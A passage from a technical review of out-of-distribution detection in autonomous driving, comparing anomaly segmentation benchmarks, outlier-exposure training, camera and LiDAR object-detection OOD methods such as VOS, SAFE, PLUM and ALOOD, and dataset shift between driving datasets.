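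The method flagged 0.82 segments per image in A2D2, compared with 0.06 in Cityscapes. Some of these segments showed new kinds of object, but others showed known classes in an unfamiliar form, such as large trucks, so 0.82 is not the rate of unknown objects.

### Where the unknown objects come from

A benchmark needs pictures of unknown objects in street scenes, and these are hard to collect. Researchers have pasted objects into photographs, rendered them in a simulator, withheld known classes from training and photographed real obstacles.

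| Test set | Unknown objects | Test images | Variety | Unknown pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Cut-outs pasted into Cityscapes | 1,000 | 12 classes | 2.5% |
| StreetHazards | 3D models in a simulator | 1,500 | 250 models | Not reported |
| BDD-Anomaly | Classes withheld from BDD100K | 810 | 3 classes | 0.8% |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Real obstacles on German streets | 1,043 | 7 types | 0.1% |
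| RoadAnomaly21 | Photographs from the web | 100 | 26 types | 13.8% |
| RoadObstacle21 | Real obstacles on roads | 327 | 31 objects | 0.1% |

Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) created *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* by pasting animals, furniture and other objects into Cityscapes validation images. The streets and camera match the training data, although the group added synthetic fog to some backgrounds. The method's weakness is that pasting can leave unnatural edges, lighting and colours.

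Fishyscapes Web, one part of the benchmark, used new objects from the internet every few months. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues improved the blending by adding motion blur, depth blur and glow. The AP of a detector that estimates the density of a network's features fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while the AP of the softmax share stayed at about 18%. The objects had also changed, but the group attributes the drop to the detector's sensitivity to visual appearance. On real obstacles from Lost and Found, the same detector reached an AP of only 4.3%.

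On those real obstacles, random scores would get an AP of 0.3%, the softmax share got 1.8%, and the best detector got 34.3%. That detector trained with Cityscapes' void pixels as stand-ins for unknown objects. Its segmentation quality, measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU), fell from 80.3% to 70.5%. mIoU divides the overlap between predicted and true areas by their combined area and averages the result over the classes.

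For StreetHazards, Hendrycks and colleagues placed 3D models of objects in the CARLA simulator and rendered the whole scene with consistent light and shadow, which avoided the artefacts left by pasting objects into images. Training images came from three simulated towns and test images from two others. The objects include moose and household items, but also whales and pirate ships, and the group warns that their sizes and positions may be unrealistic.

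To create BDD-Anomaly, the same group removed every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train from the training data, so it tests detectors on only three unknown classes. Chan and colleagues found labelling mistakes in the dataset.

| Score | StreetHazards, AUROC / AP / FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly, AUROC / AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax share | 87.7 / 6.6 / 33.7 | 87.7 / 3.7 / 24.5 |
| Largest logit | 89.3 / 10.6 / 26.5 | 92.6 / 5.4 / 14.0 |
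| Dropout | 69.9 / 7.5 / 79.4 | 90.8 / 4.3 / 16.6 |
| Autoencoder | 66.1 / 2.2 / 91.7 | 64.0 / 0.7 / 74.1 |

These values are averages of results computed separately for each image. Many other benchmarks pool the pixels of all images first, so their figures are not directly comparable with these. The autoencoder did badly because street scenes vary too much for its reconstruction error to pick out the unknown objects. Its AP on BDD-Anomaly is no higher than the share of unknown pixels.

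Lost and Found contains footage of real obstacles on German streets, filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. The original dataset labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both. Chan's group removed these and the faulty labels to make LostAndFound-NoKnown. Its 1,043 images show only 12 scenes because many are neighbouring frames of the same video.

SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks. In the anomaly track, RoadAnomaly21, an unknown object can be anywhere in the image but must not fit any of the 19 Cityscapes classes. Whether an object fits a class can be hard to decide, for example when a vehicle is between a car and a van. The obstacle track, RoadObstacle21, avoids this problem by counting anything lying on the road as an obstacle and ignoring everything outside the road. Its obstacles include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, some of them photographed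 at night or in snow.

Both tracks keep the test labels private, and researchers submit their predictions to a server. Fishyscapes also hides its test data so that nobody can train a detector to recognise it.

### Training with and without outliers

Outlier exposure is easy to adapt to segmentation. Developers usually cut objects out of COCO or ADE20K, two large collections of labelled photographs, and paste them into Cityscapes training images. The network then learns to give the pasted pixels uncertain predictions or low logits. The Fishyscapes Static test set was made in a similar way. Shoeb's group leaves it out because a detector may learn to recognise pasting, and compares published results on real obstacles instead.

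| Method | Outliers | RoadObstacle21, AP / FPR95 / mean F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown, AP / FPR95 / mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax share | No | 15.7 / 16.6 / 6.3 | 30.1 / 33.2 / 10.3 |
| RbA | No | 87.9 / 3.3 / 50.4 | Not listed |
| PixOOD | No | 88.9 / 0.3 / 50.8 | 85.1 / 4.5 / 44.4 |
| RbA | Yes | 95.1 / 0.1 / 57.4 | 79.3 / 22.6 / 59.3 |
| UNO | Yes | 93.2 / 0.2 / 77.7 | Not listed |
| LR | Yes | 92.0 / 0.2 / 78.4 | 83.7 / 100 / 72.6 |
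| PEBAL | Yes | 5.0 / 12.7 / 5.5 | Not listed |

RbA gives the clearest comparison because it was tested both with and without outlier training. Training with outliers raised its AP on RoadObstacle21 by seven points and cut its FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08%. In an average image, where obstacles cover about 2,500 pixels, that would reduce the number of known road pixels it flags from about 27,000 to about 650. But training with outliers doesn't guarantee a good result, since PEBAL also does it and has a lower AP than the plain softmax share.

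**RbA and UNO.** Both methods use Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes a set of masks and classifies each one, instead of classifying pixels separately. Let mᵢ be the strength of mask i at a pixel and pᵢ(k) the probability that the mask shows class k. The pixel's support for class k is

q_k = Σᵢ pᵢ(k) mᵢ

RbA, short for "rejected by all", adds up the support from all known classes after limiting each value with the tanh function. With higher meaning more normal, the score is

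s = Σ_k tanh(q_k)

A car pixel with a support of 0.93 for "car" and none for other classes scores 0.73, while a deer pixel with 0.10 for "car" and 0.15 for "road" scores 0.25. RbA computes this score from the network's ordinary output alone, so it works without training on outliers.

UNO adds a class for "negative" objects, which it learns from outliers. Zhao and colleagues describe its score as the sum of an uncertainty term and the probability of the negative class. With the sign reversed, so that higher again means more normal, this is

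s = max_k P(k) − P(negative)

Suppose the network gives a van 45% for car, 45% for truck and 2% for negative, and gives a deer 55% for car and 40% for negative. The van would look stranger than the deer if judged only by the largest known-class probability. UNO gives the van 0.43 and the deer a lower score of 0.15, so it flags the deer first.

Mask-based methods produce more coherent objects. However, they can wrongly flag entire regions and miss small objects, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Some of these methods also use a backbone with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

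**PixOOD** uses no outliers. It takes features for small image patches from DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large set of unlabeled photographs, and leaves that network unchanged. For each known class, PixOOD condenses the training features into a smaller set that still represents the class's variety. It then maps new features into a two-dimensional space for that class, where it estimates how likely they are to be in-distribution or OOD and calibrates the decision between the two. Finally, it enlarges the patch results to the size of the image.

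Training a segmentation network with outliers can make it worse at segmentation. Shoeb's group measured a 2.5-point drop in mIoU for RbA, although Zhao's survey describes a light version of RbA's fine-tuning as harmless to known classes. RPL avoids the problem by freezing the segmentation network and attaching a separate module to detect unknown objects. The original network still supplies the segmentation, so the two outputs can disagree, for example when the module flags a region that corresponds to no object in the segmentation.

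### Whether the gap has closed

On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the gap in AP between methods trained with and without outliers has practically closed. PixOOD reached 85.1% without outliers, compared with 83.7% for LR, the best published method in the comparison that used them. A simpler network that Shoeb's group trained with outliers reached 85.4%.

The gap is much larger when the test counts objects. The best mean F1 on LostAndFound-NoKnown was 72.6% with outliers and 51.1% without. On RoadObstacle21, it was 78.4% with outliers and 51.0% without. A detector can rank most obstacle pixels correctly and still break an obstacle into pieces or surround it with false alarms.

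LR has the opposite problem. It has the best mean F1 on both test sets but an FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. LR scores masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects from a prompt such as a point. If SAM produces no mask for an obstacle, LR has nothing to score. This probably happened for more than 5% of the obstacle pixels, so the only threshold that caught 95% of them flagged the entire road.

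RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound-NoKnown are also easier than a full street scene in one respect, because the detector has to accept only road surfaces as normal. The anomaly track includes buildings, plants and traffic from around the world. Zhao and colleagues list these results for it:

| Method | Outliers | FPR95 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | No | 54.3% | 19.8% |
| CSL | No | 7.2% | 50.4% |
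| EAM | Yes | 4.1% | 60.9% |
| S2M | Yes | 1.0% | 60.4% |

PixOOD's FPR95 was 0.3% on the obstacle track and 54.3% on the anomaly track. The web photographs also come from many cameras and places, so only a test that controlled camera and light could show which change raises the error rate. CSL, which combines pixel scores with region proposals, did much better without outliers, assuming that its anomaly-track and obstacle-track results come from the same version. Its mean F1 was still about ten points below that of the best method with outliers.

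A gap of similar size appears on RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 web photographs. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (October 2025) lists an AP of 95.2% for OoDDINO and 85.6% for cDNP, the best method it marks as training-free. That label may not be reliable, because the table also applies it to PEBAL, which fine-tunes part of its network on outliers.

Results on Fishyscapes have improved greatly since 2019. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 93.1% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found images, where the best detector in the original benchmark reached 34.3%. The comparison is rough because Fishyscapes has both public validation images and hidden test images, which may differ in difficulty.

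More recent papers still treat the use of outliers as an important difference between methods. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026) marks separately whether each method retrains the segmentation network, uses outliers or trains an extra network. It compares methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan's validation images, but there are only 10 for anomalies and 30 for obstacles, so small differences mean little. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (March 2026) points out that outlier exposure is limited by how varied and relevant the chosen outliers are. This agrees with Lee and Kang's finding for whole images that a fit on some foreign datasets may not carry over to another.

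### What the pretrained backbone adds

PixOOD's strong results without training on outliers could come from its method or from DINOv2. Shoeb and colleagues also tested simple scores on a segmentation network built on DINOv2, which helps separate the two explanations. "Maximised entropy" means training the network to be as uncertain as possible on outliers.

| Network and score | Outliers | RoadObstacle21, AP | LostAndFound-NoKnown, AP |
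|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark entry, softmax share | No | 15.7% | 30.1% |
| DINOv2, softmax entropy | No | 42.7% | 36.9% |
| DINOv2, largest logit | No | 42.7% | 60.2% |
| PixOOD, also on DINOv2 | No | 88.9% | 85.1% |
| Benchmark entry, maximised entropy | Yes | 85.1% | 77.9% |
| DINOv2, maximised entropy | Yes | 81.5% | 85.4% |

The backbone seems to help simple scores, but it doesn't explain PixOOD's results by itself. PixOOD and the largest-logit score both use DINOv2, yet PixOOD's AP is 46 points higher on RoadObstacle21 and 25 points higher on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Outliers helped the simple network about as much, raising the AP of its entropy score by 39 and 49 points. Better use of pretrained features can therefore replace much of what outliers contribute, at least for ranking pixels on the road.

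The table's entries are not strictly comparable, because the benchmark's softmax entry uses a slightly different score from the entropy used for the DINOv2 network, and its maximised-entropy entry includes an extra step that filters out false alarms. The two identical values of 42.7% may be a copying error, since the same two scores differ by 23 points on the other test set.

PixOOD also doesn't meet the strictest definition of "normal samples only", because DINOv2's pretraining photographs probably include many stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

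## Unknown objects in camera and LiDAR object detection

A pixel detector scores every part of an image, but an object detection network returns only a short list of boxes. If the list leaves out an unknown object, the rest of the car's software receives no indication that anything is missing.

### Only a boxed object gets a score

Many of the experiments on this problem use Faster R-CNN, a two-stage network. It first proposes regions that might contain an object. For each region, it then pools the features inside, predicts a known class or "background", and adjusts the edges of the box. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) explain in *FindMeIfYouCan* that object detectors usually make about 1,000 predictions per image. The network discards those below a confidence threshold, and where several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the most confident one. An OOD detector scores only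 the remaining boxes.

Training makes the network less likely to draw a box around an unknown object. Annotators label only the known classes, so the network learns to treat everything else as background, including any deer in the training images. When a deer appears on the road, the network may draw no box around it, or may box it as a "pedestrian", which gives the OOD detector a chance to flag it.

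share of unknown objects flagged = share boxed × share of boxed objects flagged

Suppose the network draws boxes around 20 of 100 deer and the OOD detector flags 18 of those 20. The detection rate for unknown objects would be 90% if measured only on boxed objects, but the car would get a warning for only 18% of the deer.

### The benchmark that came with VOS

Du and colleagues introduced VOS along with the usual cross-dataset test for object detection. They trained Faster R-CNN on BDD100K or on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 everyday classes. They ran it on subsets of COCO and OpenImages, another large photo collection, after checking by hand that the images contained no objects from the training classes. Every box the detector predicts on these images counts as OOD, whatever it covers, and every box it predicts on an ID test image counts as ID. AUROC and FPR95 measure how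 well the scores separate the two groups.

To draw its virtual outliers for object detection, VOS keeps a queue of recent feature vectors for each class and updates the means and the shared covariance from them during training. The training loss adds a term for the outliers to the usual losses for class and position. For a box b with logits zₖ, the score is a weighted version of the energy score:

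s(x, b) = log Σₖ wₖ exp(zₖ)

The network learns the weights wₖ, which helps when some classes are much more common than others. A small additional network turns the score into a probability that the box is ID.

Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, leave the object detector unchanged. They take features from four layers that combine a shortcut connection with batch normalisation. The shortcut helps preserve differences between inputs. Batch normalisation rescales values using averages from the training data, which can produce unusually large values when the input is foreign. SAFE pools these features inside each box and passes them to a small network, which has learned to distinguish ordinary training images from copies with adversarial noise:

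x_noisy = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The noise shifts each pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the object detector's error. SAFE uses the noisy copies in place of real foreign images.

The table shows the share of foreign boxes that each method accepts when it accepts 95% of ID boxes (FPR95). ResNet-50 and RegNetX are two backbones.

| Method | PASCAL-VOC, COCO / OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO / OpenImages |
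|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share, ResNet-50 | 71.0% / 73.1% | 80.9% / 79.0% |
| Energy, ResNet-50 | 56.9% / 58.7% | 60.1% / 55.0% |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet-50 | 96.5% / 96.3% | 57.7% / 60.2% |
| VOS, ResNet-50 | 47.5% / 51.3% | 44.3% / 35.5% |
| VOS, RegNetX | 47.8% / 48.3% | 36.6% / 27.2% |
| SAFE, ResNet-50 | 47.4% / 20.1% | 32.6% / 16.0% |
| SAFE, RegNetX | 36.3% / 17.7% | 21.7% / 14.0% |

SAFE's best-known result is a fall in FPR95 from 48.3% to 17.7%, with foreign images from OpenImages and PASCAL-VOC, which is not a driving dataset, as the ID dataset. With BDD100K as the ID dataset and the same foreign images, FPR95 fell from 27.2% to 14.0%. VOS also improved on the older scores without making the network worse at finding known objects. With ResNet-50, its mean average precision (mAP) on BDD100K was 31.3%, compared with 31.2% after ordinary training.

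### Which boxes count as normal

Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Proto-OOD*, criticise the benchmark's unequal set sizes. They count 10,000 BDD100K images against 930 COCO images and argue that this gives BDD100K more influence on the results. The figure of 930 may belong to another subset, because the COCO set that Montoya's group cleaned for use with BDD100K still has 1,873 images. The sets are unequal even with that figure, and the imbalance is larger for boxes. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, counted 206,339 ID boxes on BDD100K, 2,382 foreign boxes on COCO and 1,312 on OpenImages.

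This imbalance doesn't bias AUROC or FPR95, but it affects AUPR. Random guessing against OpenImages would give an AUPR-out of only 0.6%. The small number of foreign boxes also makes the estimates less certain. If all 1,312 boxes were independent, an FPR95 of 14% would have a standard error of about one percentage point. The actual error is probably larger because boxes in the same photograph are not independent.

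Chen and colleagues also point out that some boxes on ID images are wrong. In one example, the network boxes a rail as a "boat". The benchmark counts this box as ID, so an OOD detector that flagged it would score worse even though the warning would be useful. Their alternative protocol keeps only the K most confident boxes in each ID image, where K is the number of annotated objects. With PASCAL-VOC against COCO, this reduced the FPR95 of VOS from 47.5% to 35.6% and that of SAFE from 47.4% to 44.7%.

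The new protocol probably makes the test too easy. A car has no true count of the objects in front of it, so it can't use one to discard the least confident boxes. Discarding those boxes also removes difficult but correct ones from the ID group, which allows a stricter threshold.

Proto-OOD compares a box's features with an average feature vector, or prototype, for each class. Under the new protocol, it accepted 31.0% of foreign boxes on COCO, fewer than VOS did. On OpenImages it accepted 33.3%, more than SAFE's 23.0%. The paper's BDD100K results are harder to interpret because they compare Proto-OOD under the new protocol with other methods under the old one.

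### Comparing boxes of the same size

Lee, Park and Kang found that a box's size and position affect its score even when the object is familiar. Suppose half of the ID boxes are small, with a mean score of −40, and half are large, with a mean score of −20, and both groups have a standard deviation of 5. A threshold that accepts 95% of all ID boxes lies at about −46, so it flags about one in ten small familiar objects and almost no large ones. A zebra in a large box with a score of −35 is accepted, although only about one in 740 large boxes around familiar objects scores that low.

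Their method, PLUM, therefore compares each box only with ID boxes of similar size that also touch, or don't touch, the image border. There are four size levels, which gives eight groups. PLUM computes a Mahalanobis++ distance from features in the last stage of the backbone. It then corrects for the remaining effect of size within the group and ranks the resulting score S among n reference boxes with scores rᵢ:

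u = (1 + number of rᵢ ≤ S) / (n + 1)

If one of 999 reference boxes scores as low as the new one, u is 0.002. PLUM gave this value to a giraffe that the network had labeled a "horse" with 96% confidence, while a real horse got 0.92. Flagging every box with u below 5% should flag at most 5% of familiar boxes in each group, regardless of the shape of the score distribution. This guarantee requires the reference boxes to be statistically interchangeable with the new ones. PLUM takes its reference boxes from the network's training images, so the guarantee may not hold exactly.

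In practice, PLUM made false-alarm rates much more even across groups. With one threshold for all BDD100K boxes, the rate ranged from 0% to 36.6% between groups, and with PLUM it ranged from 2.6% to 5.8%. PLUM and SAFE had almost identical FPR95 on BDD100K, at 24.4% and 23.9% against COCO, and 13.9% and 14.0% against OpenImages.

Lee, Park and Kang also tested whether each score depends on the object or on the source of the photograph. They placed boxes on empty background in ID and foreign images. A score that depends only on the object should not separate the boxes in ID images from those in foreign images, so its AUROC should be about 50%. In another test, they took the familiar objects from COCO too, so that ID and OOD boxes shared a source.

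| Score | AUROC, PASCAL-VOC against COCO | Change with familiar objects from COCO | Distance from 50% on background, BDD100K against COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 83.2% | +2.1 points | 6.4 points |
| Energy | 83.6% | −1.2 points | 13.7 points |
| VOS | 89.6% | +0.1 points | 12.8 points |
| SAFE | 78.6% | −28.4 points | 43.3 points |
| PLUM | 91.5% | −0.6 points | 3.7 points |

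A loss of 28.4 points would leave SAFE at about 50%, no better than guessing. SAFE also told BDD100K background boxes from COCO ones almost perfectly, although none of the boxes contained a detected object. Its small network trains on faint pixel noise, so it may have become sensitive to differences in compression or image processing. Its low FPR95 on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it recognises unknown objects.

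PLUM does much better on these checks, but not on every pair. With PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages, it reached an AUROC of 73.5% on background boxes, so part of its success on that pair must also come from differences between the two datasets' photographs.

The position of a box can also reveal which dataset it came from. With Deformable DETR, a newer type of object detector, only 2.7% of ID boxes on BDD100K touched the image border, compared with about a third of foreign boxes. Border contact alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 65%. PLUM ignores this difference by design, which makes the comparison fairer but lowered its AUROC for that network from 95.8% to 94.4%.

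### Counting the objects that never got a box

All of these results leave out images where the detector predicts no boxes, so a network can miss most unknown objects without any effect on its AUROC or FPR95. Montoya and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K made no prediction above its threshold on 59.23% of the OpenImages images and 45.27% of the COCO images. With VOS training, the figures were still 53.72% and 40.43%.

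These percentages don't measure how often a car would miss a deer. Many photographs in COCO and OpenImages look nothing like street scenes, and a network trained on driving video may respond differently to the same animal on a road.

Montoya's group also found known objects in the OOD images, the same contamination that affects image classification tests. In the sets used with PASCAL-VOC, 106 images showed people or parts of people, and 142 showed dining tables, often because annotators had labelled the food or cutlery but not the table. The benchmark would count a correct box around any of these objects as OOD.

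The group removed such images and added new ones, checking them by hand. For networks trained on PASCAL-VOC, it divided the foreign images into "near" images, whose objects resemble known classes (foxes, bears and laptops, for example), and "far" images, whose objects do not. The images used with BDD100K are called "farther" because they resemble the driving images even less. The full benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan, has 7,767 images.

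To count missed objects, the benchmark compares predicted boxes with the annotated ones. A prediction matches an unknown object if the area the two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. Three measures then describe what happened:

unknown recall = matched objects flagged as unknown / all annotated unknown objects

unknown precision = matched objects flagged as unknown / all boxes flagged as unknown

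normalised open-set error = matched objects accepted as a known class / all annotated unknown objects

Suppose there are 100 unknown objects. The system flags 18 as unknown, accepts 12 as known classes and draws no matching box around the other 70. It also flags 12 boxes that match no annotated object. Unknown recall is 18%, open-set error is 12% and unknown precision is 18 out of 30, or 60%. The network found only 30% of the objects, which is the sum of unknown recall and open-set error.

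The group tested post hoc detectors on Faster R-CNN and two newer networks, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The table gives results for COCO images.

| Network and score | Split | AUROC | Unknown recall | Unknown precision | Open-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, energy | Near | 86.5% | 24.8% | 75.9% | 16.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, energy | Far | 82.3% | 9.9% | 66.3% | 9.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, energy | Farther | 72.4% | 3.0% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
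| Faster R-CNN, Mahalanobis | Near | 59.8% | 0.2% | 85.7% | 44.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, Mahalanobis | Far | 64.9% | 0.1% | 100.0% | 20.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, Mahalanobis | Farther | 89.5% | 3.1% | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | Near | 96.6% | 22.8% | 93.6% | 0.9% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | Far | 87.2% | 6.6% | 83.9% | 0.7% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | Farther | 99.1% | 25.0% | 33.0% | 0.2% |

On the farther split, Faster R-CNN drew a matching box around only about 5% of the unknown objects, so even a perfect OOD score could not have raised recall much above that. LaRD, an OOD detector that uses the network's internal features, had an AUROC of 96.6% there but an unknown recall of 4.2%. VOS raised the energy score's AUROC from 72.4% to 84.8%, but its recall only from 3.0% to 4.7%.

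RT-DETR with the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 99.1% on the farther split but missed three quarters of the unknown objects. Two thirds of the boxes it flagged matched no annotated unknown object. Some of these may cover real objects that nobody annotated, so the true precision could be higher.

No post hoc detector was best in every case. The energy score was among the best on Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC but had an unknown recall of 0.0% on every RT-DETR split. Averaged over the networks, the detectors correctly flagged about 14% of unknown objects in the near split. On the farther split, feature-based detectors flagged about 9% and output-based detectors about 3%.

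Montoya and colleagues conclude that objects resembling known classes are easier to find but also easier to mistake for those classes, while very different objects usually go unnoticed. For example, a bear may get a box because it looks like a dog, and may then be accepted as a dog for the same reason. The comparison between near and far objects supports this conclusion. The farther split is weaker evidence because the networks tested on it were trained on a different dataset, and RT-DETR found more objects in the farther split than in the far one.

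Lowering the confidence threshold would give the OOD detector more boxes to check and might recover some missed objects, but it would also produce more boxes on background.

### Training a network to box unknown objects

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing boxes with SynOE-OD, a method that adds one class for unknown objects to the network and trains it to box examples of that class. VOS's virtual outliers can't be used this way because they are feature vectors without a position in the image. They can only be used to train the network to judge objects that already have boxes.

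The examples come from an image generator:

1. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street, such as household items and animals.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints one of them over a known object or onto an empty stretch of road.
3. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, looks for the new object and draws a tight box around it.
4. If the generator has painted another car instead of, say, a penguin, the method restores the original picture. If Grounding DINO finds nothing, the method removes the box.

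This checking matters because the generator's output often did not match its instructions. In 1,307 cases, the generator replaced a car with another car. Restoring these cars raised the network's average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. The finished training set had 10,702 street images with 82,197 known and 15,604 synthetic unknown objects.

Ilyas and colleagues then tested the network on real obstacles and animals. They compared it with VOS and with a network trained only on known classes, counting every box from the latter as "unknown". The table gives recall, the number of false boxes, and mAP for known classes.

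| Training | RoadObstacle, recall / false boxes | RoadAnomaly, recall / false boxes | Lost and Found, recall / false boxes | mAP, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 25.5% / 144 | 60.9% / 6,772 | 28.7% / 3,932 | 42.2% |
| VOS | 2.9% / 17 | 39.8% / 2,359 | 17.3% / 921 | 42.0% |
| Synthetic outliers | 85.2% / 471 | 57.3% / 1,222 | 64.6% / 2,565 | 40.6% |

On RoadObstacle, SynOE-OD found 474 of 557 obstacles, while VOS found 16. This is the clearest evidence that scoring boxes isn't enough on real roads, because the network trained on known classes drew a usable box around only a quarter of the obstacles. However, SynOE-OD made about as many false boxes as correct ones. On RoadAnomaly, it found slightly fewer objects than the network trained on known classes, but made less than a fifth as many false boxes.

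Of the 90 objects on ChatGPT's list, 20 also appear in the test sets, so the network's results might simply reflect training on the test objects. Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 and retrained. With a ResNet-50 backbone, average precision fell by at most 1.5 points. With Grounding DINO, it fell by 3.6 points on Lost and Found, but it fell by 4.1 points when they removed 20 unrelated objects instead. Variety in the training objects therefore seems to matter more than whether they match the test objects.

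In a separate comparison, adding the extra class lowered mAP for known classes from 40.8% to 38.8%. Rare classes lost the most, with bicycles down 3.5 points and trailers down 3.2. A quarter of the altered images provided most of the benefit, raising average precision on RoadObstacle from 12.0% to 46.4%, compared with 48.7% for the full set.

### Inserted objects and rare real ones in LiDAR

*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two failures for LiDAR. Testing for them is harder than with cameras because no dataset like COCO provides LiDAR scans of thousands of everyday objects.

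In 2022, Huang and others inserted foreign objects into KITTI scans and tried to detect them by applying Mahalanobis distance, a one-class method and normalising flows to features from PointPillars, a LiDAR detector. Insertion lets researchers choose any object and put it at any distance. But a real object hides whatever is behind it, and the spacing of its points depends on the scanner and the distance. If the inserted points don't reproduce these effects, a detector may respond to signs of the insertion instead of the object, as camera detectors can respond to the edges of pasted pictures.

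In 2024, Kösel and others used real objects instead. The nuScenes dataset has nine annotated classes that LiDAR detectors normally leave out, such as animals and debris. They counted these as OOD and trained only on scenes without them. The same scanner recorded the known and unknown objects in the same traffic, so the test avoids most of the differences between BDD100K and COCO. However, researchers can test only the rare objects that were on the road and that annotators labelled. The nuScenes benchmark is better evidence for driving, but insertion is useful for objects that no recording contains.

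The 2024 method makes outliers by randomly stretching or shrinking known objects, then trains a small network to separate their features from those of normal objects. This suits unknown objects that differ from known ones mainly in size, but Kösel and colleagues say it works poorly on objects very different from the training data.

ALOOD uses language instead. It relies on CLIP, a vision-language model that represents images and sentences as vectors in the same space. ALOOD keeps only the part that handles text. During training, it describes each known object in a sentence, such as "This object is a pedestrian", sometimes adding its position, size and heading. A small network learns to turn the LiDAR features of a box into a vector v close to the vector of its sentence. For a new box, ALOOD compares v with the vectors tᵢ of the known class names:

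s = ‖v‖ · maxᵢ cos(v, tᵢ)

If a pedestrian's vector has length 12 and a similarity of 0.8 to the word "pedestrian", the score is 9.6. If a deer's vector has length 8 and a best similarity of 0.6, the score is 4.8, so a threshold between the two scores would flag the deer. ALOOD computes the class vectors in advance, so the car doesn't need to run CLIP.

Kösel and colleagues compared ALOOD with the resizing method on two versions of the LiDAR detector CenterPoint. On the version that divides space into small blocks, ALOOD had the best AUROC and AUPR-in, but the resizing method had the best FPR95 and AUPR-out. They attribute this partly to the many small unknown objects in the test data. On the version that divides space into vertical columns, ALOOD was much better. A developer who sets the threshold to accept 95% of known objects might therefore choose a different method for each version.

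ALOOD leaves CenterPoint unchanged, so it can't recover an object that CenterPoint never boxed. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid this limit by scoring every LiDAR point. They argue that earlier scoring methods work badly because they treat all classes as equally common, whereas some classes have far more points than others in a street scan. Their method learns the usual pattern of logits in the training data and uses it to adjust each point's score. On the STU benchmark, it reached an average precision of 61.31%, more than ten times the previous best. As with camera pixels, a further step must group the flagged points into objects.

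### Which of these detectors use only normal samples

Most of these methods train without real unknown objects, but several make substitutes from normal data or use models already trained on many other objects.

| Method | Stand-ins for unknown objects in training | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| PLUM and other post hoc scores | None | None |
| VOS | Virtual outliers drawn from ID features | None |
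| Proto-OOD | Artificial features made from ID features | None |
| SAFE | ID images with adversarial noise | None |
| LiDAR resizing method | Known objects at random sizes | None |
| ALOOD | None | CLIP's text encoder |
| SynOE-OD | Generated objects in street images | ChatGPT, Stable Diffusion, Grounding DINO |

Except for SynOE-OD, these methods train only on normal samples in the loosest sense of the term, though ALOOD also depends on CLIP. SynOE-OD needs no real foreign objects from the road, but its generator can produce an object such as a penguin only because it was trained on pictures of penguins. Two other methods look for unknown objects in recorded data. In *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, Du and colleagues extract them from videos. A later LiDAR method labels confident false detections in the training scans as OOD, which works only if those scans contain unknown objects and the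 network draws boxes around them.

Fewer methods qualify under the stricter sense, which also rules out using OOD data to choose settings, than the table suggests. Wilson and colleagues recommend a noise strength of about 4 to 8 for SAFE because it worked well on the OOD test sets. Kösel and colleagues multiplied ALOOD's similarity by the length of the vector because similarity alone did not separate known from unknown objects well enough, which they could learn only by testing on unknown objects. PLUM comes closest to meeting the stricter sense, since Lee, Park and Kang used no OOD data to set any part of it.

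## Familiar streets seen from another camera or city

When a manufacturer changes a car's camera or sells the car in a new city, the images will look different, even though they may contain only objects the network was trained to recognize. Researchers can study this by using a second driving dataset, with the same classes as the first, as the out-of-distribution data. It is less obvious that a detector should flag these images than that it should flag a deer.

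### Whether another driving dataset is out-of-distribution

Detectors can tell driving datasets apart. Schmidt and colleagues used Cityscapes as the normal data, averaged a segmentation network's features over each image, and measured how close that average was to the averages for the training images. This gave an AUROC of 99.9% against A2D2 and 99.8% against IDD, which shows Indian streets. A2D2 was filmed in Germany, like most of Cityscapes, so such a monitor would flag almost every A2D2 frame of a German street because it came from Audi's cameras.

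*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar result for road damage. A detector almost perfectly separated clean Cityscapes roads from damaged roads in another dataset, but also flagged ordinary lane markings. The paper calls the near-perfect AUROC a "domain-shift artifact", because the two datasets differ in camera, place and recording conditions.

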